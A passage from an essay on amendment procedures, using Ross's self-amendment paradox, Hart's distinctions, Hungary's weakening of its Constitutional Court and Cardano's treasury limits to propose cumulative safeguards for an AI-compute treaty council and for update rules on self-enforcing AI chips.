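The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that using an amendment rule to change itself was logically impossible. Suppose a constitution makes an amendment valid if, and only if, three quarters of the states approve it. The states use this procedure to adopt a new rule that requires two thirds. Suber reconstructs Ross's puzzle as an argument:

1. An amendment is valid if, and only if, three quarters of the states approve it.
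2. Three quarters of the states have approved the new rule.
3. Therefore, the new rule is valid.

The new rule contradicts step 1, because they give different results for an amendment that 70% of the states support. But a valid argument with consistent premises can't have a conclusion that contradicts one of them. If legal authority passes from old rules to new ones by logical inference, the change seems to have no authority.

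The natural reply is that the two rules apply at different times, one before the change and one after it. Ross's defenders can answer that the new rule gets its authority from the old one, so the old rule must still appear in the argument. Suber examines and rejects several versions of the timing reply. Ross himself resolved the problem by supposing an unwritten, unchangeable rule above the written one, which requires people to obey whatever authority the present authority names as its successor.

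Ross also objected that a rule can't meaningfully refer to itself. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered with a sentence of the form "nothing in this section may be amended, including this section". That sentence refers to other provisions as well as itself, so readers can tell what it covers. Suber thinks Hart was clearly right, and Ross later narrowed his objection. Drafters can therefore write a safeguard that protects itself.

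Another of Hart's distinctions directly affects the split rule. A lawmaking body has "continuing" power if it can make any law at any time except one that limits its successors. It has "self-embracing" power if it can also limit itself. If the fifteen-member body has continuing power, a majority of eight can't bind a later majority of eight, so no 12-vote rule will last. If its power is self-embracing, it can adopt a lasting 12-vote rule, but it could also permanently surrender its power to someone else.

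Despite this puzzle, Suber counts 47 US states that have amended their own amendment clauses, and he found no court case that challenged one of these changes as contradictory. He still considers the logical problem real, but concludes that law can tolerate it because law depends on what people accept.

People may even accept a new rule that breaks the old one. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first US constitution, every state had to approve an amendment. The drafters of the replacement constitution declared that approval by nine of the 13 states would be enough, and it took effect among the states that approved it. Logic won't protect a threat list's amendment procedure either, so its drafters need to write the protection down and give somebody both the power and a reason to enforce it.

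### Ten small steps

Amendments can also add up to a change that nobody would have approved in a single step. Scheppele described how Hungary's governing party weakened the Constitutional Court. Parliament dropped the requirement that most parties approve each nominee and increased the number of judges from 11 to 15. It also restricted who could bring cases, and in 2013 it barred the court from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments. Within three years, the party had chosen nine of the 15 judges. A country might have a decent reason for any one of these changes, but together they left the court much less able to block further changes.

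A council with an easily amended annex faces a similar risk. Suppose eight members can change the training limit by up to a factor of two, while a removal requires 12 votes. Ten doublings would raise the limit from 10^24 operations to about 10^27, a thousandfold increase. Reviewers who compared each proposal only with the current text would see only a doubling each time.

A cumulative limit would stop this. The council could require 12 votes for any change that would bring the total increase since the last 12-vote approval above a factor of two. The comparison has to start from that approval, not the most recent adjustment. A limit that resets every year would still allow ten doublings in ten years.

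The cryptocurrency network Cardano applies this idea to spending. Its members vote on withdrawals from a common treasury, and a "Net Change Limit" caps the total they can withdraw. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a specification and research program, warns that someone might capture a self-amending system through repeated rule changes. Software can add up withdrawals and enforce the cap automatically, but people have to judge whether a proposal serves the network's goals. The specification leaves open whether the rules for changing rules should be harder to amend than the rest.

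Changes to definitions are harder to add up than changes to numbers, so the council could keep a set of 100 test activities that were illegal when the treaty began, and publish how many of them each amendment would make legal. If the total passed five, any further loosening would need 12 votes, even if it looked like a technical correction. The council should keep some of the test activities secret, because an adversary would try to learn which ones were in the set and seek amendments that avoided them.

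A cumulative limit should apply only to loosening, so that the council can keep tightening the training limit as methods improve. If the council leaves the training limit unchanged, better methods gradually weaken it, and the cumulative limit doesn't count that weakening. The council could include it by publishing an estimate of the improvement each year and adding that to the total, though an adversary would then have a reason to manipulate the estimate.

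### Limits that a chip can enforce

In principle, self-enforcing AI chips could apply such limits without depending on a court's willingness to act. The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) originally proposed chips whose rules would restrict all later rules, so that no update could weaken the owners' privacy by, for instance, making the chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues came to believe that important parts of this proposal were probably infeasible, both technically and politically, at least for the first versions.

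Part of the technical difficulty is that some limits on updates are hard to express in terms a chip can check. A chip can easily check that a new training limit is between 10^23 and 10^24, or that future updates will still need at least three signatures. It is much harder to check Aarne and Petrie's example, a requirement that new rules not favor or harm particular states. An update might slow down one type of chip without mentioning any country, even if one country owned almost all the chips of that type. To detect the discrimination, the chip would need information about who owned the world's chips and why the approvers had singled out that type.

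Even a ban on reporting to the authorities is hard to enforce, because software can hide a message in the timing of ordinary network traffic. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no general method can decide whether any given program has a certain kind of behavior. Engineers can partly get around this by accepting only updates written in a very restricted language, or updates that come with a mathematical proof that the chip can check. But the proof covers only what the drafters stated precisely. If they forbade network messages but didn't mention timing, an update could satisfy the rule and still send the information.

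The restriction also has to survive updates, because Petrie and Aarne's design lets an update change how the chip accepts later ones. If an ordinary update can rewrite the restriction, an adversary can delete it, as Fidesz did with the four-fifths rule, and then install the forbidden rules. But nobody can correct a mistake in the restriction if the manufacturer builds it permanently into the chip.

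A sensible compromise would be to build only a few simple checks permanently into the chips, such as the minimum number of signatures, and leave everything else open to amendment. A mistake in those checks would last only until the chips were replaced.

Computers can also help test an amendment procedure before anyone adopts it. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* proposes using formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has certain properties, to check that at least one body will always be able to propose amendments. For a small set of thresholds, a program could try every permitted sequence of changes and report any that let eight members do something meant to require 12. If someone had given such a program Hungary's written rules in 1995, it would have found the two-step repeal almost immediately.
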